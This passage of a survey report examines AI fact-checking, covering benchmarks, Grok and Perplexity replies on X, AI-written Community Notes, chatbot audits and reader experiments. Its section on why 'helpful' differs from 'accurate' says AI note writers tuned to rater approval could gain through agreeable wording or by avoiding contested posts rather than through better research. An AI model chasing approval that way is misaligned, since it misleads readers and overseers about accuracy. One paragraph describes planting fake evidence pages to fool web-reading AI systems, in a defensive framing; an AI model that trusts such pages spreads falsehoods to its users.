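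The sources the search models choose could also affect whether people trust the models. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center reports in *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* that nearly 99% of the rated sources counted as generally credible, but the mix leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers could not determine whether the models, their search tools or the range of reliable sources available caused the lean.

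### Newer models and newer claims

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a smaller test of GPT-5.4, released in 2026. The model scored how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. When the researchers divided the scores into two groups, they identified 90.8% of the false and mostly false claims and 65.7% of the true and mostly true ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.725.

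Only 201 of the claims were true or mostly true, so even a modest error rate on the false ones matters. These figures imply that the model passed about 312 claims as true, but fewer than half of them, about 132, actually were. That share would be higher on a platform where most posts are true, but the model would then wrongly flag many more true posts.

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) used more recent claims, based on Community Notes written in 2025. These are short sourced notes under posts on X, which the platform shows only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. GPT-5.5 turned the posts and notes into 15,992 separate claims about politics and finance in five languages, each labelled true or false. The table shows macro-F1 out of 100 on the 3,578 test claims.

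| Model | Claim only | With extended reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Web search helped every model that had it, including Google's. Extended reasoning without search helped less reliably, and it lowered the scores of two open Qwen models by about four points each. For recent events, looking up the facts works better than recalling more of them or reasoning for longer.

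Leakage may have contributed to these gains, because the models checked claims from 2025 by searching in 2026 and could have found later reports or the notes themselves. The collection also omits most of the difficulties of real posts, because GPT-5.5 had already added missing names and dates, split mixed posts into single claims and excluded anything that depended on an image. When the researchers judged a sample independently, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels. Some disagreements concerned questions with no simple true-or-false answer, such as the status of Kashmir.

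### Sources that disagree

When sources contradict each other, counting them is a bad way to decide whether a claim is true. Glockner and colleagues read 100 MultiFC claims closely and found that 40 of the false ones had search results supporting them. For 35 of those 40, the supporting pages were misinformation. The other five claims became true later.

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreement between sources from disagreement between the parts of a claim. It describes a post saying that a new study linked Covid-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. The sources disagreed because a popular headline presented the study as proof, while the journal and epidemiologists explained that it showed no such link. The claim also combined an accurate statement, that excess deaths had risen, with a false one about the cause. A system that checks the parts separately therefore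 has to decide which matters more.

Their system, CoVer, has a language model label each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant. The model also scores the evidence on how directly it addresses the claim, whether the names and dates match, how reliable the source is and how much factual content it has. CoVer adds up the scores on each side and then checks whether the stronger side's evidence settles the claim. Before it accepts a claim, it checks again that the supporting evidence does not merely repeat the rumour.

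The researchers tested CoVer on posts from X that had attracted opposing notes. It judged 86.0% of them correctly, but about 81% of the posts in the collection were labeled "refuted". Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of supported and refuted posts judged correctly, was 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of its accuracy therefore came from labeling posts "refuted". Like VeGraph, CoVer returns "refuted" when the evidence is insufficient.

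Even these results may be too favourable. The collection derives its labels from how users rated the notes and, according to its description, CoVer keeps ratings as part of the evidence. If the test included those ratings, the system had a strong clue to the answer. In about a third of the opposing notes, the disagreement was also over whether the post needed a note, not over the facts.

People sometimes plant false evidence by publishing pages that imitate news reports or official statements, or by repeating a false story across many sites so that it seems well supported. A system that trusts polished writing or the majority of its search results is easy to fool. *Attacks by Content* treats this as a security problem for AI systems that read the web, and recommends that they compare several sources, assess how trustworthy each is and consult earlier fact-checks. This advice is sensible but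 offers limited protection when a claim is new, because no fact-check exists yet and the planted pages may be the only ones on the subject.

### Differences between languages

Most of the tests described so far use English. Saju and colleagues tested five models without search on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, and found that accuracy differed substantially between languages and topics. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. If the accuracy figure covers only the claims it answered, it gave a correct verdict on about 42% of the total. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 62.7% and declined only 10%, so on the same assumption it gave more correct verdicts than GPT-4o, but also many more wrong ones.

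Fact-checking systems do not always score highest in English. On political claims in CommunityFact, Grok-4.3 with web search scored 88.5 in Japanese, 86.1 in English, 83.0 in Portuguese, 82.5 in French and 80.2 in Spanish. These scores are hard to compare because each language has its own claims, which may be easier or harder to check. Using the same claims in every language would make the comparison fairer but would leave out local rumours. CommunityFact also covers only widely used languages with plenty of online sources, so its results cannot be used to predict performance in languages such as Khmer or Assamese.

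Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, tested 19 models without search on about 20,000 Chinese claims. GPT-4o had the best average accuracy, but it did about ten points worse on claims from after its training data ended. Human reviewers also examined 22,000 explanations from 11 models and found flaws in 4,891. The most common flaw, in about 35% of these, was invented supporting evidence. For example, one model said it was not a rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government. The police had investigated and found that no such case had occurred.

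## Fact-checking systems in use: Grok, AI-written notes and chatbot audits

Benchmark tests do not show how well a system performs in public when it has only seconds to respond. A team at Duke University made an early attempt at live fact-checking with Squash, a system built to display fact-checks on screen during speeches and debates.

*The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021) describes how Squash worked. The system sent audio to a Google speech-to-text service. A filter called ClaimBuster then picked out sentences that probably contained factual claims, and Squash compared each one with a database of published fact-checks. If it found a match, it displayed a summary of that fact-check on the screen. Squash therefore carried out only the first two steps of a check, picking out claims and matching them, and did not search for new evidence or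 judge whether claims were true.

Both steps made mistakes. The speech software turned a former governor's remark about a storm that had hurt Iowa's farmers into a sentence about "armpit sweat". The matching step paired a remark by Donald Trump about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about road permits, because both contained the word "years". The team had to add a tool that let a human editor reject bad matches.

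The biggest obstacle was a shortage of fact-checks. Squash found only two matches in more than an hour of a Joe Biden news conference. The team estimated that it needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, which ruled out state and local politics. The display also confused viewers. Each summary stayed up for 15 seconds, during which a speaker might make two more claims, and in a debate viewers could be unsure whose statement the verdict referred to.

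A chatbot that searches the web can answer without a matching fact-check. This solves Squash's main problem but removes a safeguard, because a journalist had researched every verdict Squash displayed.

### Asking Grok and Perplexity

Users of X can tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in public, usually within about a minute. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a bot on X that does the same.

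Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected these requests from across the platform for *@Grok Is This True?*. The latest version of the study, from September 2026 and retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two bots between February and September 2025, according to the summary of its main results in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841.

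In the February version of *@Grok Is This True?*, fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity, and most requests concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Users chose which posts to question, so these ratings don't measure how accurate each side's posts are in general.

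The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate some of the posts. The results changed between versions:

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts compared | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the newer comparison, the fact-checkers disagreed with each other about two times in five. Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did. With 188 posts, either agreement rate could be off by about seven points, so the 1.4-point gap between them means little. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. It can count a bot accepting a complete fabrication the same as two fact-checkers differing over whether a post is false or only misleading.

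The February version found that both bots, as they appeared on X, agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with each other. Perplexity's agreement rate was 57.7%. Versions of Grok accessed through its API, the interface for other software, did better and did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers. Wack and Warren attribute the newer 57.9% to Grok-3 but do not specify whether it came from the bot's replies or from the API. If it came from the API, it may overstate how often the answers X users received agreed with fact-checkers.

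The two bots often disagreed. On posts that both had rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and one answered "true" and the other "false" 13.6% of the time.

The February version also includes a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. The researchers showed every participant a fact-check, whereas on X, Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, according to earlier research that Wack and Warren cite.

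### What people ask Grok, and what it answers

Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included a phrase such as "is this true". Excluding deleted posts and questions about replies left 36,675 questions about 29,294 posts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sorted Grok's answers by verdict and by the sources cited.

Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of those true. Of all posts with an answer, it judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Some of the questions were probably jokes or jibes at the person who posted, but leaving those out raised the share of true verdicts only from 51.4% to 53.2%.

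These percentages describe Grok's verdicts and may differ from the real share of true posts. As a check, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the cases to a Perplexity model that searches the web. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are far above the 52.6% agreement between the two bots on X, partly because they leave out mixed verdicts and cases that Perplexity could not settle. Two models that find the same web pages can also make the same mistake.

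If about half of the posts that people question on X are true, many fact-checking systems have learned from data with too small a share of true claims. Only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are "True" or "Mostly True", so a system that tends to answer "refuted" does well on PolitiFact claims but would wrongly reject many of those posts.

Most of Grok's answers were hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Without a source, a reader cannot tell whether Grok found the right page or any page at all.

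Grok has a large advantage over Community Notes in speed and coverage. Only 968 of the posts, or 3.3%, carried a displayed note when Wack and Warren collected the data. On the same set of posts, Grok answered 30,390 questions, or about 31 for every post with a note. Its median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Displayed notes also can't correct readers who wrongly doubt an accurate post. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a questioned post was accurate, but X's rules prevent it from displaying them.

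Fast fact-checks are most useful during breaking news, when reliable sources are scarcest. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found inaccurate and conflicting answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers the year to August 2026, reports more mixed results, with Grok sometimes failing to recognise manipulated material but at other times giving accurate answers and citing professional fact-checkers. Because this second study looked at replies that mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's own fact-checking service, it favours cases in which a fact-check existed and Grok had found it.

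### How an AI-written note reaches readers

Volunteers on X propose Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X does not simply count the votes. It fits a statistical model in which each rating is approximately

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

X estimates the viewpoints from past ratings, and they largely follow the left-right divide. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, the last term explains the pattern and the note's own score stays low. Only a high score can explain why both sides like a note. X displays a note once its score passes a threshold.

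Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs X, so they are describing their own system.

X first gathers posts that users have requested notes on or questioned by tagging Grok, and sorts them into feeds by how strong the demand is. A new AI writer practises on these posts, and X tests its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A model trained on past ratings must also judge that enough of them resemble notes people have found helpful. None of these tests checks whether a note is correct or whether the linked page supports it.

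Once admitted, an AI writer may propose a limited number of notes a day, depending on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total number of its recent notes. The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with 130 helpful notes and 30 unhelpful ones out of 1,000 has a hit rate of 10% and may propose 50 notes a day. With a hit rate of 20%, it may propose 500. Human volunteers see that an AI wrote each note, and their ratings decide whether X displays it.

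The largest AI writer of Community Notes belongs to X. It uses Grok 4.20 and another version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data. Each version drafts up to three notes on a post, and the system picks the one that its model predicts people will like best. Additional filters check for problems such as missing recent context. If early ratings suggest that a published note will fail, the system deletes it.

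From June 2 to 29, 2026, X's writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. It proposed a note first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people.

The authors run the system they are measuring, but an outside count gives similar results. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In early January, it had reported a share of about 18%.

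AI notes seem to have added to human notes more than they replaced them. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes was 86% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, just before AI writers arrived. If X's AI writer still produced 52% of them, the rest would amount to about 89 notes for every 100 displayed a year earlier. Some of those came from other AI writers, so the number written by people probably fell by more than 11%. Grok may have contributed to this decline. Indicator reports that a working paper by Zhou and Hou found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all dropped below their expected trend in the three months after users could ask Grok.

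### Whether people rate AI notes more highly

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI-written and human-written notes. Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The AI writer searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 volunteers gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings.

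X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes, but the AI writers' later start may explain part of the gap. X let them see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write about it immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22.

A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score even if people like it equally well, because X's model pulls every score towards zero, and pulls harder when there are few ratings. In a simplified version, a note with n ratings that average m above expectation scores m × n / (n + k), where k sets the strength of the pull. If k were 10, a note with 22 ratings would score 69% of m, and one with 51 ratings would score 84% of m.

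To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The order then reversed, with an average score of 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. A larger share of AI notes would also have qualified for display (2.40%, compared with 1.89% of human notes), but that difference was not statistically significant. Both shares are low because this analysis had only about eight ratings per note. The analysis supports the conclusion that the same people liked the AI notes slightly better, but it doesn't establish that X would have displayed more of them if they had arrived earlier.

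A separate analysis used all the ratings, on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"). Moderate and left-leaning raters each scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The advantage of AI notes was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

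*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the American think tank R Street, reports a much bigger lead for AI notes. It covers the 24 AI accounts active between September 2025 and March 2026. Of their 31,464 notes, 18.0% earned display, more than double the rate for human notes. The lead is probably bigger mainly because R Street included all human notes, many of them on posts that few raters ever saw. Li and Bakker looked only at posts that users had already flagged, where 18.02% of human notes earned display, about twice the rate across the platform.

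The studies' results are closer for notes that raters judged either helpful or not helpful. Among these, R Street found that 88.8% of AI-written notes and 68.5% of human-written notes were rated helpful. Li and Bakker's figures imply about 92% for AI and 81% for people.

X has also combined AI and human note-writing. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes that volunteers rate and suggest changes to, in repeated rounds. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. X still displayed these joint notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, in large part because too few volunteers rated them. The joint notes mostly covered posts with no other note.

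### Why "helpful" does not mean "accurate"

A helpful rating records the opinion of volunteers who may not have checked the note's sources, and X never compares the note with a verified answer. An accurate note on a divisive subject can miss out on a helpful rating because one side dislikes it, and a note that too few people see stays undecided whatever its quality. A wrong note can be rated helpful if it sounds neutral, cites a respected source and contradicts nothing that either side believes.

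People can also manipulate the ratings. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found users organising on Telegram to push the ratings of notes already shown on X back below the display threshold, even though the facts in those notes had not changed.

This matters more for AI notes than for human ones, because developers tune their systems to the rating. An AI writer is allowed to submit more notes if raters like its work, and X's own AI writer chooses among its drafts by predicted approval. Better research would raise an AI writer's success rate, but so would more agreeable wording or avoiding posts people are likely to disagree about. The volunteers in Li and Bakker's test said the AI notes had more neutral language and better sources, but a note can have both and still be wrong.

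Some evidence suggests that displayed notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But those notes cover one subject and predate AI writers. None of the comparisons between AI and human notes had fact-checkers verify the notes.

In October 2025, the television channel MSNBC posted video of large crowds in Boston at the No Kings protests against Donald Trump. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly stating that the video was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, confirmed that the video was current. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread widely. Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted, and MSNBC faced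 public accusations of manipulation. The AI writer eventually posted a correction.

CJR found other AI notes with basic errors. One dated an incident to September 2025 and described this as after Trump's presidency had ended, apparently because the model had no information about his second term. Raters blocked that note too, but the Boston video shows that a draft can cause harm before enough people have rated it.

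### Two audits of chatbots with opposite headlines

In August 2026, two organisations published tests of how chatbots respond to false claims. Full Fact reported dozens of major errors and concluded that chatbots cannot replace fact-checkers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that they did "surprisingly well". The tests differed in almost every respect:

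| | Full Fact | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Ones that Full Fact was about to debunk, mostly about images and video | 15 false stories that Russian, Chinese or Iranian sources had spread |
| Questions | A neutral question about each claim | A neutral and a leading question about each story |
| Timing | Just before Full Fact published its article, and again afterwards | Mid-July 2026, for stories from December 2025 onwards |
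| Systems | Three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, through APIs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web access |
| Result | 39 major errors in five months | About three-quarters of answers debunked the story |

Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. It lists 33 mistakes from before its articles appeared, and 27 of them concern a picture or video. Grok, for example, identified footage of a fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv during an Iranian missile attack. Grok made 23 of the 33 mistakes and ChatGPT made 9, and some were made by several models.

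A model asked about a picture has to recognise where it came from, and there may be no text online that identifies it until a fact-check appears. NPR and NewsGuard instead asked chatbots about events they could look up in text. One false story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

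Timing probably matters as much as the type of claim. Some of the stories in the NPR test were months old, so there had been time for reliable reports to appear. Full Fact questioned the models again after publishing its articles, which gives a rough idea of the effect. Every model that had been wrong about a fake photograph from a Ryanair flight now answered correctly, and several other answers improved, often citing Full Fact. Some answers did not improve, and two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok corrected its answer about an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

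The same pattern appeared in the tests on PolitiFact claims, where models did far better when they could find the published fact-check. NPR and NewsGuard mainly tested whether chatbots can find an existing refutation, while Full Fact's first round tested how they respond before one is published, when a false claim is spreading fastest.

The companies objected to both tests. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used an API instead of the normal ChatGPT service, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images. This is a serious limitation, since a model that cannot open a link must answer without seeing the image. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, so Google's test does not show how Gemini would have answered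 before they were published.

Google also called the questions in the NPR test rare and unrepresentative, and argued that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. NPR had counted an answer as a success only if it opened with a correct response, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A careful reader might have noticed this warning, but many people would have stopped reading before they reached it.

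NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. Chatbots failed to challenge the stories less often than searches failed, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. The test has only 30 questions, all in English, so small differences between products are unreliable. The broad result is still useful because people who don't ask a chatbot usually search the web rather than consult a fact-checker.

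Other audits fall between the two. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on 10 false claims in the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions. Many questions got reliable answers, and no answer to the more sensitive questions repeated the central falsehood. The most common weaknesses included giving outdated figures and presenting rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere in it.

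### Claims that need several facts

None of these studies or audits reports its results by number of hops, so they cannot show whether Grok, an AI writer or a chatbot does worse on claims that need four documents than on claims that need one. The researchers saw only the final answers, so they also could not distinguish a search that found nothing from a judge that misread the evidence.

Some of the individual mistakes do look like breaks in a chain of reasoning. In one case described by Full Fact, Grok took a Manchester City Council document about a lease as evidence that preparations for "Number 10 North" had begun before Andy Burnham's election to Parliament. The document was genuine but had nothing to do with that project, and Grok had skipped the step of establishing a connection between them.

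DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a similar gap in a joint note during that election. A post with 2.9 million views showed a screenshot in which one candidate, Spencer Pratt, seemed to have received none of a batch of 24,000 votes. Grok's draft confirmed this and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. The screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but only because of a delay in the Associated Press's results. Grok had checked whether the screenshot was genuine but not whether the vote count was correct, which would have required a second source. The note did not get enough support to be displayed, and later versions corrected it.

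Researchers could measure how common such failures are. Wack and Warren have released the identifiers of every question and post in their sample, so annotators could record how many documents it takes to check each claim and compare Grok's verdicts with their own. Tracing the cause of each mistake would be harder, because about 70% of Grok's answers cite no source.

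## What fact-checks do to readers, and what fact-checkers need

Even an accurate fact-check may not change what people believe or share. Researchers have tested the effect on belief by showing people fact-checks and asking what they think, and the effect on sharing by tracking how posts spread on X before and after a note appears.

### An early experiment with ChatGPT

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. One group of 1,049 said whether they believed each headline, and the other 1,110 said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, some could click to see it, and some saw human fact-checks.

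The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two "unsure". It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labelling three true, four false and 13 "unsure". *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts the model's overall accuracy at 52%.

The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believed (or would share) minus the percentage of false ones. The table compares each group with people who saw no fact-checks.

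| What people saw | Change in discernment, belief | Change in discernment, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer under every headline | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT's answer if they clicked | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human fact-checks | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

Only the human fact-checks made a statistically significant difference. ChatGPT's answers did affect what people believed, but often in the wrong direction. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 12.8 percentage points. When its answer about a false headline was uncertain, the share who believed it rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because readers took "it is possible" as partial support.

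The study did not compare human and AI fact-checks on equal terms. The human fact-checks always gave the right verdict, stated it in the opening sentence and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers also collected data from the group that saw human fact-checks in 2024, a year after the rest. The human fact-checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed only three of the true headlines.

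People who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were also more likely to believe false headlines, even ones it had correctly labeled false. They may have clicked because they already believed the headline and wanted confirmation. People who consult a chatbot about a post could be doing so for the same reason.

### Newer models shift trust in both directions

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a much stronger system on 705 Americans. Their chatbot used GPT-5.1 with live web search and had two versions, one with left-leaning news sources and instructions and one with right-leaning ones. In the first study, 412 people used both versions, and in the second, 293 people chose one. Participants rated their trust in each of eight political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after asking the chatbot about it.

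The chatbots correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones, depending on the version and the study. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right verdict raised it. The chatbot therefore had to be right most of the time to help, which probably explains much of the difference from the ChatGPT experiment. The chatbot's political leaning had little effect, even when it differed from the participant's.

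"Unverifiable" verdicts had less consistent effects. They lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, whereas uncertain responses from ChatGPT had increased belief in them. They lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 in the first study but raised it by 0.19 in the second. Readers may respond differently to a clear "unverifiable" label than to a vague paragraph, but neither experiment tested this directly.

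The design probably inflates the effects somewhat compared with ordinary use. Everyone had to question the chatbot and then rate the same headline again, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The false headlines also came from fact-checking sites, which the chatbots were instructed to cite where possible. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when a chatbot can find an existing fact-check, but it is weaker evidence about new rumours. The preregistered experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* also found that AI fact-checks can make people's beliefs more accurate.

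Warning labels from human fact-checkers have similar benefits. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%. But the researchers labelled only false headlines, so these figures don't include the harm from mistaken labels.

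### Whether readers catch a chatbot's mistakes

Readers could avoid some of this harm by checking the chatbot's sources. Liao and Sundar tested ways to encourage this in an experiment with 477 people, which McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Participants asked a health chatbot a question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. They found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

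The researchers also compared four designs: no verification tool, a small icon warning of possible errors, an optional button for checking the answer, and a button that people had to click before continuing. Trust in the chatbot fell only among those who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants given the optional button used it, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the button itself may have reduced trust less than the result suggests. Because the chatbot gave only false answers, the experiment cannot show whether the tools would help people separate good answers from bad ones or just make them doubt everything.

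Regular use of a chatbot might also weaken people's own judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items with pictures were real or fake. Discussing an item with GPT-4o, which could search the web, improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The study is small, and everyone used the chatbot, so fatigue or harder items could also explain the decline. Before the study, the researchers removed items that the chatbot misjudged, so the 21% improvement is a favourable estimate.

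### How a small error rate produces many false warnings

The headline experiments used equal numbers of true and false claims. Most posts on a real platform may be true, in which case a system will make many more mistakes for each false post it catches.

Suppose a system checks 10,000 posts, of which 500 are false. It catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 20% of the true ones, the same rates as ChatGPT in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. It will flag 450 false posts and 1,900 true ones. About 81% of its warnings will be wrong, compared with 18% if half the posts were false.

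The next table repeats the calculation for other mixes of posts and adds a better system that wrongly flags only 2% of true posts. Both systems catch 90% of the false ones.

| False posts among 10,000 | False posts flagged | True posts flagged at a 20% error rate | Share of warnings that are wrong | True posts flagged at a 2% error rate | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
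| 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 18% | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,800 | 67% | 180 | 17% |
| 500 | 450 | 1,900 | 81% | 190 | 30% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,980 | 96% | 198 | 69% |

If 500 of 10,000 posts are false and a system catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag only about 50 of the 9,500 true posts before more than one warning in ten is wrong. That is an error rate of about 0.5% on true posts, far lower than the chatbots in either headline experiment achieved.

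In the study by He and colleagues, a wrong "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline slightly more than a correct one lowered trust in a false headline. A system whose warnings are mostly wrong could therefore reduce trust in accurate posts more than in false ones.

A platform can improve the odds by checking only posts that users have questioned. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok judged about half of such posts on X true, a share close to that in the first row of the table. Choosing which posts to check can therefore matter as much as improving the judge.

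### Notes reduce sharing, but most of it happens first

Three studies compared X posts that displayed a Community Note with similar posts that did not, to estimate how much a note reduces reposting. They are *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024), *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), and *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025).

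| Study | Posts in the main comparison | Fall in reposts after the note appeared | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | 1,286 | 49% | 16% |
| Chuai and colleagues | 40,968 | 62% | 15% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | 40,078 | 46% | 12% |

The three studies chose their comparison posts differently. One compared posts whose notes had just passed the score needed for display with posts whose notes had just missed it, another matched posts by author and content, and the third matched posts by their growth before the note appeared. Their similar results make it more likely that the notes themselves caused the drop.

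The total effect is much smaller because notes arrive late. In the first study, notes took about 15 hours on average to appear, and by then a typical post had received almost 80% of its reposts. Halving the rest would reduce the total by only about 10%. The actual reduction was 16% because popular posts tended to get notes sooner. Chuai and colleagues found that posts received half of their reposts within about six hours, while the median displayed note took 18.1 hours to appear. They estimated that showing every note two hours after the post would have reduced total reposts by 53%.

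Notes reduced views even less. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that posts with a note averaged 2.73 million views, 5.5% fewer than the 2.89 million they would have had without one. Most people who would have seen these posts therefore still saw them, many before the note appeared. The data don't show whether those who saw the note stopped believing the claim.

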